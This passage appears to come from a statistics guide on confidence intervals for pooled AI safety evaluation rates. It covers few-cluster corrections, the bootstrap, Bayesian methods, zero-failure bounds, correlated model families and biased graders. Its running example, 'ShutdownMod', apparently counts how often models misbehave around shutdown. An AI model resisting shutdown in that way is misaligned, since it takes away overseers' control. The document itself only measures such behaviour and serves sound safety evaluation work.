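Suppose $G$ models have equal numbers of trials and their observed rates vary around the population average $p$ with variance $\sigma^2$. The clustered standard error measures the spread of the rates around the pooled rate $\hat p$ instead of $p$. The pooled rate sits in the middle of the observed rates, so the spread around it is smaller:

$$\sum_g(\hat p_g-\hat p)^2=\sum_g(\hat p_g-p)^2-G(\hat p-p)^2 .$$

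The right-hand side has expected value $G\sigma^2-\sigma^2=(G-1)\sigma^2$. Multiplying the variance by $G/(G-1)$ removes this bias exactly.

The corrected variance estimate is right on average but varies a lot from study to study. With seven models and normally distributed rates, the standard error falls between 45% and 155% of its true value in 95% of studies. Standard errors that are much too small produce intervals that miss the true value, and ones that are too large in other studies do not make up for these misses. The t distribution with $G-1$ degrees of freedom allows for this with a multiplier larger than 1.96.

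| Models | Coverage with 1.96, no correction | Coverage with 1.96 and $G/(G-1)$ | Multiplier needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84.6% | 87.8% | 2.776 |
| 7 | 88.0% | 90.2% | 2.447 |
| 20 | 92.9% | 93.5% | 2.093 |

This calculation does not use the number of trials per model. More trials bring each observed rate closer to that model's true rate, but seven rates still give only six independent pieces of information about how much models differ.

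A different kind of limit theory seems made for this situation. Bester, Conley and Hansen proved in 2011 that the ratio of error to clustered standard error follows the t distribution with $G-1$ degrees of freedom when the number of clusters stays fixed and the clusters themselves grow. However, the proof needs equal cluster sizes and a central limit theorem inside each cluster. MacKinnon and colleagues point out that the second requirement fails even in the simplest case, where every observation in a cluster shares one random effect. If model $g$ has $m$ trials and the between-model variance is $\tau^2$, then

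$$\operatorname{var}\!\left(\frac{T_g}{\sqrt m}\right)=v+m\tau^2 ,$$

where $v$ is the variance of a single trial within a model. The theorem needs this quantity to settle down as $m$ grows, but the second term grows without limit. In ShutdownMod it is already about 190 times the first. The t multiplier is therefore exact only if the models' true rates are normally distributed, the same requirement that limits Kojevnikov and Song's test for two large clusters.

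### Leaving out or separating the models

The jackknife can improve on the clustered formula when trial counts differ. Writing $\hat p_{(-g)}$ for the pooled rate without model $g$, its estimate of the variance is

$$\frac{G-1}{G}\sum_g\left(\hat p_{(-g)}-\hat p\right)^2,\qquad \hat p_{(-g)}-\hat p=-\frac{T_g-n_g\hat p}{n-n_g} .$$

The ordinary clustered formula divides each model's residual total by $n$, while the jackknife divides it by $n-n_g$, the number of trials left after removing model $g$. A model with most of the trials therefore contributes far more to the jackknife than to the ordinary formula. In the study where one of 20 models has 100,000 trials, the jackknife standard error would typically be close to the correct 3.9 points instead of 0.7. It would still depend almost entirely on the comparison between the large model and the others.

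With equal trial counts, $n-n_g$ is the same for every model, and the jackknife reduces to the clustered formula with the $G/(G-1)$ correction. Most designed AI evaluations have nearly equal counts, so the jackknife has little advantage over that formula.

Ibragimov and Müller's test starts from a separate estimate for each cluster. For a safety rate, the evaluator computes each model's own rate, takes the unweighted average $\bar p$ and the standard deviation $s$ of the $G$ rates, and compares

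$$\frac{\sqrt G\,(\bar p-p_0)}{s}$$

with the t distribution with $G-1$ degrees of freedom, where $p_0$ is the hypothesised average. At the 5% level the test remains valid, though conservative, when the estimates are normal with different variances. This helps when some models have fewer trials than others. But MacKinnon and colleagues note that it relies on the same central limit theorem inside each cluster, so lasting differences between models undermine it too. For ShutdownMod it gives the familiar t interval, −0.6 to 8.0%.

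### Flipping the signs of the deviations

The wild cluster bootstrap avoids the t distribution by generating its own critical values. To test whether the population average is $p_0$, an evaluator can proceed as follows:

1. Compute each model's deviation from the hypothesis, $T_g-n_gp_0$.
2. Multiply each deviation by 1 or −1, chosen at random with equal probability.
3. Compute the average of the new deviations and divide it by its own clustered standard error.
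4. Repeat for many sign patterns. The p-value is the share of patterns whose ratio is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

The confidence interval contains every $p_0$ that the test does not reject. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend imposing the hypothesis before flipping signs, as described here, rather than using residuals from the estimated rate.

If the deviations are independent and symmetric around zero, every sign pattern is equally likely, and the test is valid with any number of models. But with few models there are few patterns, which limits how small the p-value can be. Reversing all the signs gives a ratio of the same size, so the two-sided p-value always includes at least the observed pattern and its mirror image. Seven models have $2^7=128$ patterns, so the smallest possible p-value is $2/128=0.016$. Five models have 32 patterns and a smallest p-value of $2/32=0.0625$,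 so a 5% test with five models can never reject a hypothesis.

With five models, the test result can depend on whether the p-value counts ties. The formula in *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023), a later paper by MacKinnon and colleagues, counts only patterns strictly more extreme than the observed one. If an evaluator enumerates all the patterns, this formula can give a p-value of zero, and the 5% test rejects a true hypothesis 6.25% of the time.

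For small $G$, both papers recommend drawing the multipliers from Matthew Webb's six-point distribution instead. Its values are $\pm\sqrt{0.5}$, $\pm1$ and $\pm\sqrt{1.5}$, which give 279,936 combinations for seven models and 7,776 for five. P-values below 0.05 become possible with five models. But the extra combinations only rescale the same five deviations, so they add no information about the models, and the symmetry argument no longer makes the test exact.

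With equal weights, sign flipping gives an interval that can be checked by hand. Seven rates have 127 non-empty subsets, and the interval runs from the third smallest to the third largest of the subset averages. For ShutdownMod, the third smallest is the average of Fable 5's and Grok 4.6's rates, and the third largest is DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate alone, so the interval is 0.2% to 8.5%. It cannot extend below zero because an average of observed rates cannot be negative. Its coverage is 95.3% if the models' rates are symmetric around their average, but ShutdownMod's do not appear to be.

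### How well the corrections work

MacKinnon and colleagues say there is "no magic number" of clusters that makes the usual methods safe, although some economists have proposed 50. The clustered standard error with a t multiplier is fairly reliable with 20 clusters in very favourable cases, but it can fail with 200 or more in unfavourable ones. MacKinnon and colleagues are particularly concerned about having 12 or fewer clusters, even when the clusters are balanced. They recommend routinely using both the jackknife and the wild bootstrap, and trying further methods if the two disagree. They also consider the number of clusters more important to report than the number of observations.

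They tested the methods on survey data about American teenagers. They added an invented treatment, which could not have had an effect, to regressions for hours worked, employment and school enrolment. The table gives the range of false-positive rates of nominal 5% tests across the three outcomes and several numbers of treated states, with 10,000 repetitions each.

| Method | Clustered by region (9) | Clustered by state (51) |
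|---|---|---|
| Usual clustered standard error, t multiplier | 7.3–9.1% | 7.0–10.0% |
| Jackknife standard error, t multiplier | 4.5–5.5% | 4.9–6.6% |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | 4.9–6.8% | 4.6–5.8% |

Without clustering, the false-positive rate was between 42 and 62%, although even the smallest of the datasets had almost half a million people.

The encouraging results for nine regions do not carry over directly to a pooled safety rate. The jackknife did better than the usual formula because the regions contributed unequally to the regression, and this advantage disappears when models have equal trial counts. The errors were also fairly symmetric, unlike those in an average of rates near zero, because the invented treatment could place a state with unusual outcomes in either the treated or the untreated group.

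The 2023 paper introduces three further versions of the wild bootstrap. One uses jackknife standard errors, one rescales the deviations by leaving out each cluster in turn, and one does both. In earlier simulations by MacKinnon and colleagues, the new versions outperformed the original in many circumstances, especially with many explanatory variables or very unequal clusters. For a plain average over models with equal trial counts, all four versions give the same p-value.

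### The Bayesian alternative for small evaluations

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that evaluators with fewer than a few hundred data points should not use intervals based on the central limit theorem. On a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, some of these intervals extended outside [0, 1] and others had zero width. In simulations with 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals had 92.5% coverage.

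They also simulated clustered data, in which one AI model answers questions grouped into tasks. The mathematics is the same if the clusters are models instead of tasks. For each dataset, they drew an overall success rate $\theta$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and a number $d$ from an exponential distribution with mean 1. They then drew each task's success rate from a beta distribution with parameters $d\theta$ and $d(1-\theta)$, and each answer was correct with that probability. The intraclass correlation is $1/(1+d)$, so a small $d$ produces tasks that the model either nearly always passes or nearly always fails.

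For datasets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 values of $\theta$ and generated 200 datasets from each. Ordinary and clustered standard errors both gave incorrect coverage in small datasets. The only method with the right coverage at every size was a Bayesian one built on the same beta distributions. It draws 10,000 pairs of $\theta$ and $d$ from their priors and weights each pair by the probability of the observed counts given that pair. It then resamples the values of $\theta$ with those weights and reports their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

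This success is less informative than it appears, because credible intervals are mathematically guaranteed to have the right average coverage when simulated parameters come from the same prior that the analysis uses. To address this, Bowyer and colleagues also generated data from other distributions of $\theta$, including one concentrated near 17%, and from fixed values of $\theta$, and coverage stayed close to ideal. These checks varied the overall rate but not the distribution of $d$, which is harder to estimate than the rate when there are few clusters.

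The prior on $d$ strongly affects the results for rare behaviour. ShutdownMod's intraclass correlation of about 0.06 corresponds to a $d$ of about 15, and an exponential prior with mean 1 assigns a probability below one in a million to values that large. Data from seven models are too few to outweigh this prior. In a rough numerical calculation, applying the method to ShutdownMod with these priors gives an interval from about 4 to 35%, with a median more than three times the models' observed average. An evaluator would need a prior that allows for models with similar, low rates. Choosing one raises the same difficulty that hierarchical models have with few clusters.

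Bowyer and colleagues reject the t distribution as well. It improved coverage in their comparisons of two AI models, but with very few questions it gave intervals for the difference in success rates that were more than 100 percentage points wide. They also say they know of no readily available non-Bayesian method for clustered yes-or-no data.

Survey statisticians do have one. Korn and Graubard proposed it in 1998, and Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, tested a variant of it on simulated text classification, with each person's texts as a cluster. The method first converts the clustered data into an equivalent number of independent trials, reduced further to allow for few clusters:

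$$n^*=\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{\widehat{\operatorname{var}}(\hat p)}\left(\frac{1.96}{t_{G-1}}\right)^2 .$$

Here $t_{G-1}$ is the multiplier from the t distribution. The method then uses $n^*$ in the Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions. With $z=1.96$, it is

$$\frac{n^*\hat p+z^2/2}{n^*+z^2}\;\pm\;\frac{z}{n^*+z^2}\sqrt{n^*\hat p(1-\hat p)+\frac{z^2}{4}} .$$

The Wilson interval moves the centre towards one half, much as if the evaluator had added two unsafe and two safe outcomes, and it never extends below zero.

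In Anglin's simulations, a classifier's accuracy averaged 90% and varied between people with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Each of 5 to 50 people supplied about 30 texts. Intervals that ignored clustering had about 65% coverage. With 20 people, adjusting an interval closely related to the Wilson interval for clustering alone raised coverage to 93.0%, and adjusting for the number of people as well raised it to 94.7%. A bootstrap that resampled whole people had coverage below 90% when there were fewer than 20. The simulated error rates are skewed, with many near zero, so they resemble safety data more closely than normally distributed rates do.

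For ShutdownMod, $n^*$ is about 73. The table compares the resulting interval with the other intervals for the average rate across models like the seven tested.

| Method | What it assumes about the models' rates | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered standard error × 1.96 | There are many models | 0.3 to 7.1% |
| Clustered standard error × 2.447 | Rates are normally distributed | −0.6 to 8.0% |
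| Sign flipping | Rates are symmetric around their average | 0.2 to 8.5% |
| Adjusted Wilson | The average varies like a proportion from $n^*$ trials | 1.2 to 10.8% |
| Bayesian, Bowyer and colleagues' priors | Rates follow a beta distribution, probably very spread out | About 4 to 35% |

None of these assumptions is clearly right for seven models with rates between 0 and 12%. The adjusted Wilson interval is the most plausible of the five, because it cannot go below zero and extends further above the estimate than below it.

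### When one model in ten is dangerous

An evaluator who gets a negative lower limit can replace it with zero without reducing coverage, since no true rate is negative. But the negative limit is also a sign of skewness, which can make the upper limit too low. If a sample happens to contain few dangerous models, both the estimated rate and the clustered standard error are too small.

Suppose one model in ten misbehaves in 40% of its trials and the others never do. The population average is then 4%, close to ShutdownMod's. A sample of seven models has a $0.9^7$, or 48%, chance of containing no misbehaving model. In that case every observed rate is zero, and the interval runs from 0 to 0. Samples with at least one misbehaving model almost always give a t interval that contains 4%, so the interval's coverage is 52%. Coverage is 41% with five models and 88% with 20. Even a million trials on each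 model would not change these figures.

The other corrections fail in the same samples. The jackknife gives a standard error of zero because leaving out a model doesn't change the estimate. Sign flipping gives an interval of zero width because every subset average is zero. The adjusted sample size $n^*$ becomes zero divided by zero. An evaluator would need 29 models to have a 95% chance of including at least one dangerous model.

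### No failures in 21,000 trials

Suppose seven sampled models each complete 3,000 trials and none ever misbehaves. Bowyer and colleagues note that a standard error of zero wrongly suggests certainty. An exact calculation avoids this by asking how high the true rate could be before a clean result became unlikely. If all $n$ trials are independent with the same rate $p$, a clean result has probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the one-sided 95% upper limit

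$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac3n ,$$

which statisticians call the rule of three. For 21,000 trials the limit is 0.014%.

The limit also holds for a fixed list of models with different rates. If the trials are independent and model $g$ has rate $p_g$, the probability of a clean result is

$$\prod_g(1-p_g)^{n_g}\le e^{-\sum_g n_gp_g}=e^{-n\bar p} ,$$

where $\bar p$ is the trial-weighted average of the seven rates. A clean result therefore limits that average to 0.014%, but only for the prompts tested. If the trials came from 50 tasks, as in ShutdownMod, and the claim extends to other tasks, the evaluator has observed only 50 independent draws. Up to 5.8% of such tasks could be of a kind that provokes these models, because $0.942^{50}$ is about 5%.

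For a claim about other models, there are only seven draws. If a share $q$ of all models would fail detectably in 3,000 trials, seven randomly chosen models all pass with probability $(1-q)^7$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$q=1-0.05^{1/7}=0.35 .$$

At 95% confidence, up to 35% of models could therefore be of a kind that fails detectably. This limit assumes that the evaluator drew the models at random and independently, and that a model of this kind would almost certainly fail at least once during the test. A model with a true failure rate of 0.2% would do so with probability 99.8% if its trials are independent, so "detectably" means at a rate of about 0.2% or more. The two-sided exact interval that Bowyer and colleagues describe puts 2.5% in each tail, which raises the limit to 41%.

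| Claim after 21,000 clean trials | Main assumption | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate of the seven models on these prompts | Runs are independent | 0.014% |
| Share of similar tasks that provoke these models | The 50 tasks are random draws | 5.8% |
| Share of similar models that fail detectably | The seven models are random draws | 35% |

The last limit concerns how many models are dangerous, but the average failure rate also depends on how often those models fail. If dangerous models might fail every time, the average rate in the population could be as high as 35%. If no model fails more often than Qwen 3.8 27B did in ShutdownMod, the average is at most about 4%. The clustered Bayesian method with Bowyer and colleagues' priors gives an upper limit of roughly 18%. The clean trials provide no basis for choosing between these figures, because they contain no example of a dangerous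 model.

Testing more models is the only way to lower the 35% limit substantially. With no failures, the limit is 14% for 20 models and 5% for 59. An evaluator with a budget of 21,000 trials could run about 356 on each of 59 models. This would make the test on each model less sensitive, with a 95% chance of detecting a rate of about 0.8% instead of 0.1%.

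## Models that share ancestry or graders

Clustering by both model and prompt still assumes that the models are independent, and so does the hierarchical model. Several models may descend from one base model or be trained on the same data. One automated grader may score all of them, or thousands of apparently separate deployments may run a single model. Each of these links can create dependence that remains after accounting for shared prompts.

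### The correlation floor

Suppose the true rates of $G$ models each have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair of rates has correlation $\rho$. The variance of their sum consists of $G$ variances and $G(G-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$ each. Dividing by $G^2$ gives the variance of their average:

$$\frac{G\sigma^2 + G(G-1)\rho\sigma^2}{G^2} = \frac{\sigma^2\,[1+(G-1)\rho]}{G} = \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{G} .$$

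Adding models shrinks only the last term of the variance, so the variance never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$. The average across $G$ models is as precise as an average across $G/[1+(G-1)\rho]$ independent models, and that number cannot exceed $1/\rho$.

The clustered standard error leaves out this floor for the same reason it leaves out the effect of shared prompts. With the $G/(G-1)$ correction, the squared standard error has expected value $(1-\rho)\sigma^2/G$, which is the last term alone. The table assumes normally distributed rates and uses the t multiplier for the number of models.

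| Models | Effective number, $\rho = 0.1$ | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval | Effective number, $\rho = 0.3$ | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.4 | 88% | 2.5 | 73% |
| 20 | 6.9 | 74% | 3.0 | 49% |
| 100 | 9.2 | 43% | 3.3 | 23% |

The evaluator cannot use the data to detect a correlation common to all pairs of models, because such a correlation makes the models' rates look closer together, just as a smaller $\sigma$ would.

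### What studies of correlated errors measure

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, where each question has three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, this agreement rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. On that leaderboard, sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement, and sharing a base architecture with 7.6 points more.

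More accurate models also agreed more with each other, even when they had different developers and architectures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend after adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

Models from the largest developers can make highly correlated errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 open-weight models problems that call for rough numerical estimates. The models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. With that trend removed, the errors of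 different models still had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69 across problems. Errors were not distinguishably more alike within model families than across them.

None of these figures can serve as $\rho$ in the formula above, because they measure whether two models fail on the same questions, whereas the floor depends on whether the models' overall rates move together. The same questions can be hard for two models whose overall rates are unrelated.

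Two-way clustering allows for any dependence between trials on the same prompt, including extra agreement between related models. It does not account for dependence between different models' trials on different prompts. That dependence arises when related models have similar overall rates of unsafe behaviour, so the relevant evidence is how similar those rates are.

### Similar rates within a family

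Related models seem to have similar safety behaviour. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that refusal and harmful compliance vary less within model families than between them. For example, the rate of needless refusals on one test rose only from 6.6% to 8.6% between Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and harmful compliance stayed below 0.12%. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) compared 18 models from six developers. The ranking of developers was fairly consistent across 14 kinds of undesirable behaviour, with a concordance of 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, although models from the same developer also varied substantially.

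The largest body of evidence comes from *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which covers 192 models and eight safety benchmarks. For 134 of the models, the researchers checked whether a 40-item test could tell each pair apart on at least one benchmark. It could not do so for 41 of the 8,911 pairs, and 24 of those 41 shared a developer. Across all 192 models, only about 7% of pairs share a developer.

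An evaluator can allow for dependence between related models by treating each developer or family as one cluster and adding up the residual totals of all its models before squaring. Results from models in the same cluster may then depend on one another, but the clusters must be independent.

Grouping related models together leaves fewer clusters. Suppose five developers each contribute four models, and the models' rates have a correlation of 0.6 within a developer and zero between developers. The average of the 20 rates then has variance $\sigma^2(1+3\times0.6)/20 = 0.14\sigma^2$, the same as for about seven independent models. Clustering by model gives a standard error that is too small by a factor of about 1.8. Clustering by developer accounts for the correlation but leaves only five clusters, so the t multiplier rises from 2.093 to 2.776. The resulting interval is about 2.3 times as wide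 as the one from clustering by model.

A developer or family effect serves the same purpose in a hierarchical model. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of multilingual evaluation, includes a family effect and warns that confidence intervals would be too narrow without it.

### How many lineages are in 192 models?

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used their 192 models to study benchmarks, not to estimate a pooled rate. Their list nevertheless shows how far a count of models can exceed a count of lineages. It has 36 developers, led by Alibaba with 36 models, Mistral with 19, OpenAI with 17 and Google with 16. If every model has the same number of trials, the effective number of developer clusters is

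$$\frac{192^2}{\sum_h k_h^2} = \frac{36{,}864}{2{,}826} \approx 13 ,$$

where $k_h$ is the number of models from developer $h$. The standard error would be less reliable than this suggests. Lee and Steigerwald's worst-case measure, which assumes perfect correlation within clusters, gives an effective number of about four.

Some of the 36 developers share model lineages. The list includes Nous Research and NVIDIA models built on Meta's Llama, a Nex AGI model built on DeepSeek V3.1, and two DeepSeek models distilled into Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Merging these six developers into one cluster would group 68 models, 35% of the total, and reduce the effective number of clusters to about six. That is probably too cautious, because one distilled model doesn't make all of DeepSeek's models related to all of Alibaba's. Two-way clustering by developer and base model would instead let a derived model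 belong to both its developer's group and its base model's group.

Models can be related even when their names don't show it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found two catalogue entries whose answers differed from each other on 8.0 to 9.4% of items. Each entry's answers differed from its own earlier answers on about 10%, so both entries were probably serving the same weights. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

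An evaluator with access to the weights can test directly for common ancestry. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes tests that reliably separated related from unrelated pairs among 21 models descended from six base models. The tests also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, was not independent of Meta's Llama 2-70B. Such checks matter most for samples from public repositories, which host millions of models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that a substantial share of these models derive from relatively few base releases.

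Family labels are still a rough guide. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biological research prompts, found that three releases in Anthropic's Opus line differed in how well their refusals separated harmful requests from harmless ones. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, argue that counting providers or families is a poor way to judge whether models will fail independently. Across 38 models, they measured how well one model's responses to open-ended prompts helped compress another's, after allowing for length and the mix of characters. Pairs with less shared structure gave the same wrong answers less often on all ten benchmark families tested, though the association was modest. An evaluator could use a measure like this to look for related models that the labels miss, but nobody has yet shown that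 it predicts similar rates of unsafe behaviour.

### One grader for every model

Many evaluations use a language model to decide whether each response was unsafe. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured how much the result depends on that grader. Three graders judged 141 responses from four models to prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Each grader judged every response eight times under each combination of five wordings of the grading instructions and three settings for randomness, for a total of 50,760 judgements.

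Disagreement between graders over particular responses accounted for 44% of the total variance, while the wording of the instructions and the randomness setting each accounted for less than 5%. The graders disagreed mainly about which responses were unsafe, not how many. This share stayed between 33% and 45% when any one grader was left out, so no single unusual grader was responsible. It rose to 61% with three leading proprietary models as graders. These shares depend on the scale of measurement because 94% of the judgements were "safe", and on a log-odds scale the 44% becomes 87%.

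An interval that ignored the variance from the grading pipeline had 80% coverage, compared with 93% for one that included it. The wider interval still leaves out any bias the graders share, because Messing treats graders as fixed. He notes that averaging over graders would not remove such a bias.

A short calculation shows why no clustered standard error can detect the bias of a single grader. Suppose the grader wrongly flags a share $f$ of safe trials and misses a share $m$ of unsafe ones. A model with true rate $p_g$ then has the expected observed rate

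$$q_g = (1-m)\,p_g + f\,(1-p_g) = f + (1-m-f)\,p_g .$$

The false alarms add the same $f$ to every model's rate. Clustered standard errors depend only on deviations from the pooled rate, so $f$ cancels out, whether the clusters are models, prompts or developers.

For example, suppose the true average is 3.6% and the grader flags 2% of safe trials and misses 20% of unsafe ones. The observed average is then 4.8%. The differences between models shrink to 0.78 times their true size, which would reduce a model-clustered standard error of 1.74 points to about 1.36. The interval is centred on the wrong value and is narrower than it would be with a perfect grader. Adding more models would narrow the interval around 4.8%.

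An evaluator can correct the average by estimating $f$ and $m$ from trials that people have checked, then solving for the true rate:

$$p = \frac{q-f}{1-m-f} .$$

The correction has its own error. If people check 200 safe trials, the uncertainty in $f$ alone gives the corrected rate a standard error of about 1.2 points. All models share this error, so its variance has to be added separately to the clustered variance.

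Adding graders helps less when they make the same mistakes on the same items. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had already judged. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula at the start of this section, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding similar graders could never raise that above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single grader.

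A grader may also score some model families more leniently than others. Goel and colleagues tested nine graders and found that each gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after controlling for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%). In a safety evaluation, this kind of bias would look like a real difference between families. The $f$ and $m$ in the correction would then differ by family, and people would need to check trials from each family.

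### Many deployments of one model

In the earlier example, an auditor sampled 400 deployments at random and got a standard error of 0.27 points. Suppose all 400 run the same model. The confidence interval is still valid for the average rate across that model's deployments at the company, because the model's weights help define this population and would stay the same if the audit were repeated.

For a claim about AI models in general, the same data contain one draw. If models' rates have variance $\sigma_a^2$ and the deployments of one model have variance $\sigma_d^2$ around that model's rate, the variance of the average over $D$ deployments is

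$$\sigma_a^2 + \frac{\sigma_d^2}{D} .$$

Adding deployments reduces only the second term. If models vary as much as ShutdownMod's do, the first term alone makes the standard error at least 4.65 points, about 17 times the auditor's figure. The auditor could not discover this from the 400 deployments because they all run the same model. If the deployments were spread evenly over $M$ independent models, the first term would be $\sigma_a^2/M$, and the models would be the clusters.

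Fortuna and Bertalanič found similar correlated errors in repeated answers from one model. Averaging 30 answers to the same problem reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%, because all 30 shared the model's error on that problem. Across problems, the 30 answers were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones.

### Holding the link fixed

Defenders of clustering by model can reply that correlation depends on what the claim holds fixed. Write the rate of model $g$ as $\mu + F + a_g$, where $F$ is the effect of everything that today's models share, such as training data and methods, and the $a_g$ are independent. If $F$ varies between repetitions, it has variance $\rho\sigma^2$ and creates the correlation floor. If the claim concerns models built with today's data and methods, the target is $\mu + F$, and $F$ causes no error. The clustered standard error then estimates the remaining variance,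 $(1-\rho)\sigma^2/G$. For seven models with a correlation of 0.3, coverage rises from 73% to 95%.

This reply works for influences that all models share equally, because a regulator concerned with current models need not consider how they would differ if developers had trained on different data. But limiting the claim to current models does not make Nous Research's fine-tunes of Llama independent of Meta's own models, because the two groups share more with each other than with the rest of the sample.

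Holding the developers fixed as well can remove that link, provided the evaluator counts each derived model with its base. The claim then applies to models from the listed developers, in the proportions in which they appear in the study. Before computing the standard error, the evaluator subtracts each developer's average. This subtraction requires at least two models per developer.

An evaluator can treat the grader as fixed too. The interval then describes how often this grader would flag responses from models like these, which is enough for tracking changes as long as the grader stays the same. Someone who wants to know how often the models actually misbehave still needs the human checks.
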